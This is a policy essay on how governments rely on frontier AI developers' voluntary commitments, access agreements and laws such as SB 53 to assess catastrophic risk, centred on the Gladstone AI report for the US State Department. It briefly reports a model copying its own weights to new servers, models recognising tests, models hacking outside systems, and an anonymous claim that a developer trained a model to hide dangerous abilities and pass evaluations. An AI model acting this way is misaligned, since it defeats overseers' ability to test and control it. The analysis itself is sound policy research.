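# Frontier AI Developers' Safety Commitments and Their Role in Government Assessment of Catastrophic Risk

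## Why governments need AI developers to assess catastrophic risk

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta and xAI compete with them. To judge whether these models could cause a catastrophe, governments have to rely on the companies for most of their evidence. Since 2023, the companies have supplied some of that evidence through voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their conduct that no statute requires. Formal oversight, which gives a public body legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties, is rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, found that only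 a few jurisdictions were starting to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

Who counts as a frontier developer depends on the definition. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, instead sets a numerical threshold. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, and a "large" one if it also has revenue above $500 million a year. The threshold is easier to check than the Seoul definition, but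 it may miss some capable models because developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes limits based on training less reliable.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a study that the company Gladstone AI prepared for the US State Department, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. California's threshold is much lower. Under SB 53, a single incident qualifies if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A bad industrial accident could reach that level. A company and an official can therefore both say "catastrophic" and mean very different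 events.

Most of the concern falls under two headings. One is weaponization, the deliberate use of an AI system to do mass harm. For example, a person with no laboratory training might use a model to choose a pathogen, obtain the materials and grow it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

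Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a company sets a model to work on its own software, and the model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after engineers shut down the original. A small piece of this has happened in a laboratory. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. (Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model; whoever holds them can run it.)

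Experts disagree sharply about loss of control. Some find it plausible that it could lead to human extinction, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control. By September 2026, however, OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Such hacking requires some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control, but control is not lost as long as someone can still switch the model off.

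Governments have recognised both weaponization and loss of control as dangers. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 of them signed a declaration that referred to catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in Lawfare). The two dangers require different tests. To assess weaponization, an official asks what a malicious person could do with the model that they could not do without it. To assess loss of control, the official has to find out how the model behaves when it works alone, which is hard because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

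### What officials need to know, and who knows it

A government risk assessment is a review that a government conducts or commissions to judge how likely and how severe a danger is. To assess a new AI model, reviewers need to know what the model can do, what prevents its misuse, how well its developer secures it, and what the developer plans to do next.

Assessing a model's risk starts with its capabilities, because a model that cannot help with a weapon needs no safeguard against doing so. The standard tool is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Developers run these evaluations before release and publish some of the results in a model card (or system card), a document about the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They usually keep the rest private. Bengio and colleagues point out that only developers know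 what data they used and what safety problems came up during development, and that developers have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Officials who test a public model may therefore be testing a weaker one than the developer has. They also cannot build their own copy for comparison, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and at the recent rate of growth the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

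*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could report about its safeguards: its methods for shaping the model's behaviour, its monitoring, its customer screening, and the occasions when these procedures failed. The failures are probably the most useful of these to a government and the least likely to appear in a model card.

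Security matters because a thief who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. The research organisation RAND has a five-level security scale, which runs from protection against hobby hackers to protection against the world's most elite attackers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* concludes that outsiders cannot say exactly where each company stands on that scale, although Google has described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. The article also reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how its researchers design models.

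A company's plans, including its next training run and the intended uses of its models, are the hardest thing to see from outside. Some of those uses never reach the public, and a company can use a new model for its own AI research months before any release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore proposes that developers report the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models they use internally. In the worst case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

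CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier technologies and so had a direct view of them, whereas private companies hold the critical facts about frontier AI. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, compare AI with other industries. Aviation regulators can inspect a new aircraft from end to end, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. AI regulators have had no equivalent access, and the effect was visible in early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models.

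Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure, but they may also have worse ones. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to argue that firms that control the evidence about a risk may have incentives to conceal or distort it. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A risk assessor would have wanted to see those warnings at the time.

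AI developers also depend on governments, because they lack the classified weapons knowledge that a serious test of weaponization may require. CSET cites a working arrangement in which the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

### One model, four routes

A government can ask an AI developer for information, get the developer to promise it, sign an access agreement, or compel disclosure by law. To see how these differ, suppose an American company has finished training a model called Larch and will release it in two months. Its biologists have found that Larch can guide an untrained person through much of the work of making a dangerous virus, but the company's leaders are unworried because they think existing checks on buyers of biological materials will stop any attacker. (This case is based on a scenario in *AI Emergency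 Preparedness* (2024), in which company leaders hold the same view while government scientists try to track the danger.) A government official hears a rumour about Larch.

The official in the Larch case can ask the company for its safety policy. In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading companies for theirs, and six published them on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The official might receive the company's safety framework, a published policy that says which model capabilities, called thresholds, trigger which safeguards. She would learn that the company tests for biological risk and what it intends to do when a model crosses a threshold, but not how Larch scored. Frameworks also tend to make only loose commitments to share information with governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*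 (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its text relied on "may" and "aim to". If the company ignores her request, she can do little except complain in public.

A government official is better placed to get information from a company that has already promised to share it. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight promises to the US government, known as the 2023 White House commitments. One was to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. The official can now quote that promise when she asks for the biologists' findings. She may get a summary, but the company decides how much it contains. The Seoul commitments, for instance, provide for sharing sensitive details with the home government only "as appropriate".

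A company that refuses to cooperate faces some embarrassment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House commitments carried no penalties and created no monitoring mechanism, though it grants that voluntary measures let companies try different methods. Around the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The latest American promise is similar. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord) on 29 September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

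With a signed agreement, the official can get access to Larch itself. Pre-deployment access lets a government test a model before its public release, and two public bodies specialise in this testing. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart launched as the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it was renamed CAISSI. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced.

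So the official's own scientists can now ask Larch biological questions and try to get around its safeguards, instead of relying on the company's summary. They may still learn little about how the company protects the weights or about Larch's successor. The company can also still refuse. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

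Governments can also fail to get access to a model when its developer is willing to provide it. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed itself by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models to request for up to 30 days of early access. This scheme might pass over Larch altogether, because a model that is good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not meet that test.

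The remaining option is to require disclosure by law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If our official works in that office and the company has assessed Larch's internal use, the company must send her a summary. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer.

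The legal route is therefore the hardest for a developer to refuse, but in this case it gives her less than the signed agreement did, because she gets a document and no access to the model. Legal requirements can also be revoked. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump later rescinded the order, but the voluntary White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues observe, remained in place.

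Behind these routes lie four sorts of document, which differ in who can rewrite them.

| Document | Example | Who can change it | If the company departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | A safety framework | The company alone | Criticism |
| Promise to a government | The Seoul commitments | Each company can walk away | Criticism, with a government entitled to complain |
| Signed agreement | The August 2024 memoranda | The company and the agency | Joint testing may stop |
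| Legal duty | SB 53 | The legislature | Civil penalties |

The same practice can move down this table over time. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 as its own policy. Eight months later, the Seoul signatories each promised governments that they would publish one. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish one.

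### Main events, October 2022 to December 2024

- **October 2022:** The US State Department commissions Gladstone AI's assessment.
- **30 May 2023:** Heads of leading AI companies sign a statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **25 July 2023:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee.
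- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join the White House commitments.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework.
- **26 October 2023:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces Britain's AI Safety Institute.
- **27 October 2023:** Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs the executive order with reporting duties for developers.
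- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park.
- **December 2023:** EU negotiators reach provisional agreement on the AI Act.
- **February 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute launches.
- **26 February 2024:** Gladstone AI dates its action plan for the State Department.
- **21 May 2024:** Britain and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments, with 16 companies.
- **May 2024:** 27 nations agree to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, as UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports.
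- **July 2024:** Apple joins the White House commitments.
- **29 August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **31 December 2024:** Cut-off for the public evidence that Wang and colleagues used to score companies on the White House commitments.

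## The State Department's commissioned assessment and what company insiders told it

The US State Department asked for a study of catastrophic risk from AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who later wrote the study, had run an AI start-up and began briefing American officials on the dangers of AI in 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that was responsible, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

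Gladstone AI, the brothers' four-person company, won the $250,000 contract. The third author was Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had been Gladstone's chief executive. They consulted more than 200 people over thirteen months, delivered a 247-page action plan on 26 February 2024, and published it on 11 March. A companion volume, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million or more, so the government's assessment cost less than 1% of what OpenAI had spent on that one model. That budget could pay for interviews and reading, but hardly for independent tests of frontier models.

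### Who spoke to Gladstone

Harris and colleagues list their sources as officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the AI developers. In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said his team heard from executive, policy, safety and capabilities staff at the leading developers (capabilities staff work on making models more powerful). He said the team also sought out sceptics of AI risk, university researchers, AI auditing companies and civil society groups. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan names the developers as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and says the interviewees included "top executives".

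None of these accounts names an executive, gives the number of company employees among the 200, or separates what leaders told Gladstone from what their staff said. "Top executive" could mean a chief executive or a head of public policy, who would know very different things about how a company guards its models. So company leaders took part in this government review, but nobody outside it can tell what they contributed.

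Gladstone also approached technical researchers individually because, as Edouard Harris explained at the launch, conversations with policy staff and leadership had not been enough. By contrast, a government that requests a safety policy or signs a testing agreement gets its information through the company, which decides who speaks. Many of the researchers would talk only anonymously, Edouard Harris wrote in a thread quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). In a second TIME article, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Jeremie Harris said that many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke out in public.

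Contracts may have been another reason for silence. *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a series of forum posts, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to speak badly of the company, and that OpenAI had used similar agreements. Habryka based the claim about Anthropic on private information, so outsiders could not check it.

Gladstone tested its drafts in workshops where representatives of several American agencies and experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for weaknesses in the analysis and recommendations. This was a sensible check on the sections about weaponization, since a biological weapons expert can judge whether a proposed route to an attack is realistic. But the most striking findings concerned matters such as whether a San Francisco company could keep a spy away from its model weights, and such an expert probably knew no more about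 those than Gladstone did.

### What the insiders described

The most specific complaints concerned security. TIME reports that many technical staff privately believed their companies could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. According to the assessment, attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the US government directly helped the companies, if they had not succeeded already. Edouard Harris said staff at one company had a running joke that their poor security did more for America's adversaries than the adversaries' own efforts.

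Gladstone kept interviewing insiders after it delivered the plan. In June 2024 the Harrises told The Washington Times (2024) about employees who took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and about people who ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. They also relayed a second-hand story that a security official at one developer was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling his company's work had appeared. The Harrises found this baffling, since a competent thief would have no reason to reveal what he had taken.

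Gladstone is right about the official's reasoning, but Edouard Harris went further than its evidence when he said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's concerns, pointed out that no stolen model weights had turned up. He guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt to steal them. Other kinds of theft are better documented, such as the 2023 hack of OpenAI. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* also noted that the Justice Department had just charged a Chinese national with trying to steal AI secrets for two Chinese companies.

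Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The general finding has held up fairly well. In January 2026, experts on panels summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still thought that many developers' security was closer to that of a university or a start-up than to the level their models' strategic value required.

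One insider told Gladstone that their company had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another worked for a company that expected the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks. This person thought the company lacked the means to contain such a system. Mowshowitz recounts a story from the full report in which a major developer tested newly enhanced AI agents with no monitoring and no controls. He thought the danger was probably minimal at the time but that the test set a terrible precedent. That judgement looks better after OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026.

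The pressure also affected whom the companies hired. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that developers were increasingly recruiting people who cared more about advancing capabilities than about addressing risks. But he also found that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome government safeguards. Both observations make sense if each company fears that slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead. Nevo later made the same argument about security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that a company that invests heavily in protecting its models puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other market leaders follow.

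According to the survey by Harris and colleagues, researchers also told Gladstone that hedge funds had tried to recruit AI developers' technical staff with salaries well into the millions of dollars. Gladstone thought it likely that certain funds were secretly building advanced AI, but it inferred this from their money, talent and incentives and cited no example of such a system.

The complaint with the most serious consequences for government was about dangerous-capability evaluations. If a developer knows the questions in advance, it can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it gives acceptable answers. Teaching a model to hide a dangerous ability this way is easier than removing the ability, so the model can pass and remain as dangerous as before. A person with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices told Gladstone that the company was doing this. The accusation comes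 from a single anonymous source and concerns an unnamed company, and no one else can confirm it.

Even an honest test cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, though it can reveal some. For example, users discovered some abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, only long after its release, according to the survey. The survey therefore advised regulators not to rely heavily on evaluations, shortly after President Biden's executive order had asked for rigorous standards for them. As a partial remedy, Mowshowitz suggests that a separate team could run the tests, change them often and keep the details from the people who build the model. The developer would also have to give up control over who does the testing, which had not happened by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still depended on companies' voluntary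 cooperation, and one interviewee remarked that they had to stay on the companies' "good side".

### The 4% to 20% estimates

In December 2023, Gladstone privately asked some researchers at frontier AI developers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan describes this as the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" that year, and says the authors called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias.

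In his thread, Edouard Harris worded the question differently, as the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. A company's reckless decision in 2024 that led to disaster in 2030 would count under Harris's wording but perhaps not under Egan's. The phrase "global and irreversible" is also imprecise. Mowshowitz asked whether an AI campaign that swung a presidential election would qualify. He was willing to put his own estimate near the bottom of the range if a catastrophe meant at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, but he would have thought the figures absurdly high for human extinction.

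If the estimates are read as annual rates, a constant risk of 4% a year compounds to about 34% over a decade, and 20% a year to about 89%. None of the researchers claimed that the risk would stay constant, but the calculation shows how much the implied risk depends on whether they meant their estimates as annual rates.

No such incident is publicly known to have happened in 2024, which counts against the estimates, but only slightly. A researcher who said 20% gave an 80% chance to a year without an incident, while a sceptic who said zero was certain of one. Such a year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the researcher's view over the sceptic's by 0.8. For a researcher who said 4%, the factor is 0.96. If the question was about being on a path to catastrophe, 2024 may not have settled it at all.

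The bigger weakness is the sample, which Harris described in his thread as "a handful" of researchers. The range also doesn't show how many of them gave estimates near each end. In October 2023, by contrast, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on that survey gives a median estimate of 5% for an outcome like human extinction, or 10% on one version of the question. These figures concern a worse outcome over a much longer period, so they neither confirm nor refute Gladstone's. They do show that serious concern was common in the field, not just among a few of Gladstone's contacts.

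The poll is useful to officials as a warning. Some people who were building the most advanced systems thought there was a real chance of disaster within a year, which is a good reason to find out what they had seen. But the estimates are not a sound basis for setting a budget or a threshold, because nobody can tell what population they represent or exactly which event they describe.

### Private concerns and public warnings

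Executives had been warning the public about AI for more than a year when the plan appeared, so Gladstone's informants were not exposing a danger that their employers denied. The plan's bibliography includes news reports on the May 2023 statement about extinction risk and a January 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged caution.

Executives mostly warned about the technology and its future, while staff complained about current problems at their own companies. A chief executive can say that AI might end humanity and still seem responsible, even visionary. But admitting that the company cannot prevent theft, or that it is training a model to pass a safety test, would alarm customers and attract regulators. Executives' public statements, including testimony at hearings, are therefore a poor guide to how well a particular company manages its risks.

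Companies may also have limited what their researchers could publish. The survey by Harris and colleagues reports concerns that internal legal teams were stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in papers and other public communications. Researchers at large American technology companies also suggested that the prospect of regulation influenced which safety research their employers published. If so, a government that relied on published research would have underestimated how worried the researchers were. But the survey does not identify the companies or how many people raised these concerns, so the practice may have been common or limited to a few cases.

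Jeremie Harris told TIME that the people who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. He took this as a sign that knowledge leads to concern. The concern could also come first, since people who already worry about AI tend to choose jobs in AI safety.

### How far to trust the testimony

Anonymity allowed staff to speak, but it also makes their claims hard to check. A company cannot rebut a charge that might be about a competitor, and readers cannot tell whether three alarming stories come from three companies or one. Gladstone presumably knows, and it could have privately given the State Department more detail than it published, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

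Mowshowitz makes the sharpest criticism of the evidence. The full report quotes only three of the roughly 200 people Gladstone met when it argues that developers have no adequate means of preventing loss of control. A sceptic could assume these were the three most worried, each describing their greatest fear. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their company was unprepared. He believed Gladstone's account, but mainly because he already held that view, and he thought an informed sceptic would have no reason to change position.

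The way Gladstone found its informants makes the problem worse. The brothers already had friends at the leading developers, and Jeremie Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Such a project attracts worried employees more than contented ones. One truthful witness is still enough to establish that a company ran agents without monitoring, but even a thousand volunteers could not show that most staff think their company is unsafe.

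The Gladstone team also had views of its own. Edouard Harris maintained that they began with concerns but no preconceptions, and looked for reasons to change their minds. This is hard to reconcile with their history. He and his brother told VentureBeat that they had left their previous company to look into the risks of AI, and that a year before ChatGPT they were already teaching senior defence officials about loss of control. Beall left Gladstone and launched a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, on the day the plan came out. The group aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024.

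The testimony may still be true. In Gladstone's favour, it consulted sceptics, published the caveat about its own poll, and said it was independent of large technology companies and ideological groups. Mowshowitz adds that it had no funding from or links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that critics often suspect of being behind warnings about AI. But Gladstone chose the witnesses, selected the quotations and wrote the policy recommendations, and no outside party repeated its interviews.

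The State Department paid for the assessment but did not adopt it. The plan's first page states that it does not reflect the views of the department or the US government. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use, and that people in the field disagreed about how serious and urgent the risk was.

### What Gladstone wanted the government to do

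Gladstone grouped its recommendations into five "lines of effort". It put emergency measures first, to gain time to build permanent ones, because it thought AI was moving too fast for ordinary policymaking.

The first line, for the next one to three years, would create an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, and tighten controls on the supply of AI chips. The second would prepare the government for an emergency through training, warning indicators, and contingency plans. The third would fund safety research and develop standards. In the fourth, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and license developers, and would establish civil and criminal liability. The fifth would extend the system abroad through a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint control of the chip supply chain.

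Gladstone accepted that some developers invested in safety out of genuine concern, but it did not think goodwill was enough. It expected the first company to build AGI to take most of the economic rewards, which gave every company an immediate reason to build larger systems and little immediate reason to spend on security that brought in no money. Under these conditions, a company is most likely to break a safety promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Gladstone still recommended asking developers to adopt the interim safeguards voluntarily if the government could not impose them. Mowshowitz did not expect the major developers to accept a voluntary pause at any specified level of training without much stronger evidence of danger.

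The licensing system would depend largely on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers could train models freely below a certain level, would need permission to train and release them above it, and would be banned from training them above a higher level. Gladstone based these limits on the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. Emergency planners would first decide how much warning they need, and regulators would then set limits that provide it. Gladstone's worked example aimed for 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

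As Mowshowitz describes the example, regulation starts at 10²³ operations and becomes stricter at 10²⁴, where Gladstone thought leaked weights could pose a significant national security risk. The example treats models above 10²⁵ as too dangerous to develop. California's later threshold is ten times higher and does not ban anything. An outside estimate put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean the model, released a year earlier, was already above Gladstone's highest threshold. TIME, however, described the example limit as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

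The plan also gave the government emergency powers to suspend a licence or, in the extreme, halt all frontier development. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

### Objections and replies

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. American policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, and he did not expect this to change without an outside shock. His objection was political and did not address whether a limit would make people safer.

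Mowshowitz liked the tiered structure but thought the example limits would badly damage American competitiveness and push AI development overseas, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. The lowest ceiling he considered realistic was 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Gladstone replied in the comments on his post that the numbers only illustrated how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the figures as a proposal anyway. His concern was reasonable, because an example that would make existing products illegal is likely to get more attention than the method behind it.

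Compute limits also weaken over time. The survey estimates that training a model like GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020 and about $500,000 in 2023, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. To the extent that the savings come from algorithms, developers can build a more dangerous model each year under the same limit. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post added that a legal ceiling would itself encourage researchers to get more out of less compute. To address this, Gladstone suggested that the new agency could lower a threshold when it discovered dangerous abilities, and might explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. It conceded that blocking publication could harm the American AI industry and might prove unworkable.

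The recommendation on open weights was probably the most contentious. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Gladstone wanted the authorities to consider urgently whether to outlaw this for powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Allen sympathised with the concern but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. The low cost of removing a model's safeguards persuaded the team, since a developer cannot recall a published model once a user has done this. The team's survey puts the cost of adapting a model for use as a weapon in the hundreds of dollars.

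That reply explains why publication is risky but does not answer Allen's question, because publishing weights in Paris is as irreversible as publishing them in California. Gladstone would address foreign developers through the treaty and the chip controls of its fifth line of effort. A domestic ban would therefore depend on an international agreement that would come last on Gladstone's schedule.

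Mowshowitz also thought that Gladstone had ignored the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies can learn to turn rules to their advantage. He still preferred regulation to doing nothing. According to Egan, Gladstone did acknowledge that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI advanced more slowly than expected.

### What became of the study

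The bureau had commissioned the report to help it decide whether to monitor AI alongside other dangerous technologies. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided. The White House responded to the plan by praising President Biden's existing executive order and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, without endorsing a licensing agency or a limit on training.

In June 2024 Gladstone AI issued a policy guide for Congress that covered licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. Its announcement quoted praise from Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said that Gladstone's briefings had helped the department's leaders prepare for generative AI well before ChatGPT. A company's press release is likely to flatter it, but Bunnell's account suggests that Gladstone may have influenced officials more through briefings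 than through its 247-page assessment. By the end of 2024, Congress had not passed the legislation that Beall's group wanted.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own plan, with a name similar to that of Gladstone's plan but largely opposite aims. It called for removing regulations and supporting open-source AI, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). But it accepted, as Gladstone and many others had, that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, and it provided for the federal government to evaluate frontier models for them. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed both the acceptance of these risks and the provision for evaluations.

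## Executives at hearings, summits and advisory boards

Gladstone's informants mostly spoke anonymously, but the heads of AI companies advised governments under their own names. An executive who does this is at once an expert witness on what the technology can do, an advocate for a particular policy, and the head of a company whose conduct is under review.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a short opening statement to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that increasingly powerful models posed risks that would require government intervention, and he suggested licensing and testing models above a threshold of capabilities. He also said that OpenAI's own GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any comparable model in wide use. Senators could hardly check this claim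 during a hearing, though they could debate the licensing proposal on its merits.

### The White House and Downing Street, May 2023

Twelve days earlier, Altman had gone to the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting, and President Biden dropped in to tell the four men that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). The White House (2023) said they discussed openness with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate AI systems, and protection of those systems from attack. Its summary included risks to national security but not human extinction. The executives committed only to "continue engaging" with the administration.

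Officials addressed the executives mainly as heads of companies. Harris said afterwards that the private sector had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products, as Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* reported. The administration announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes that day, but before the meeting, so the executives' arguments there cannot have prompted it. The White House commitments, which these four companies and three others made eleven weeks later, were a clearer follow-up to the meeting. Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders before the commitments were made, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), but only in the week of 13 July, more than two months after the executives' visit.

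Executives discussed catastrophic risk more openly in London. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. The executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce on AI, which had £100 million in initial funding.

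Six days later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Not everyone in the industry shared their view. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who worked at Meta, had not signed. Sunak's guests therefore represented the companies most willing to talk about extinction, and a meeting with Meta might have produced a different statement.

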